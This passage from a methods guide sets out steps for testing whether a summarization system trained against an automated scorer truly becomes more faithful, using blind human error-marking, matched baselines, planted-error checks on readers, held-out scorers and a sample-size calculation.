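2. **Include a fair comparison.** They draw 300 test articles at random and summarize each with the original system, the new one, and an ordinary system that matches the new one in length and copying. If the method involves training, they repeat it at least three times, because adding articles doesn't reveal how much the result varies between runs.
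3. **Have readers mark errors against the source.** One reader per article sees all three summaries in random order, without system names or the reference summary, and marks every unsupported passage. A summary with no marks counts as faithful. Two more readers repeat the task for 60 of the articles to measure agreement.
4. **Measure coverage separately.** Other readers list each article's most important facts before seeing any summary, then check which of them each summary includes.
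5. **Test the readers.** The researchers mix in 40 summaries with one known error each, half of them in confident wording and half in cautious wording. The share that readers catch shows how many errors they probably miss elsewhere, and whether tone affects them.
6. **Report every check side by side.** The human result appears with its margin of error next to the gains on the optimized scorer, on a held-out scorer of a different kind, and from judges that never supplied a reward. If only the optimized scorer and its close relatives show a gain, the study has not found an improvement in faithfulness.

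If the new and original systems get different verdicts on 30% of the articles, 300 articles give a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points and an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about nine points. Detecting a three-point gain would take about 2,600 articles.
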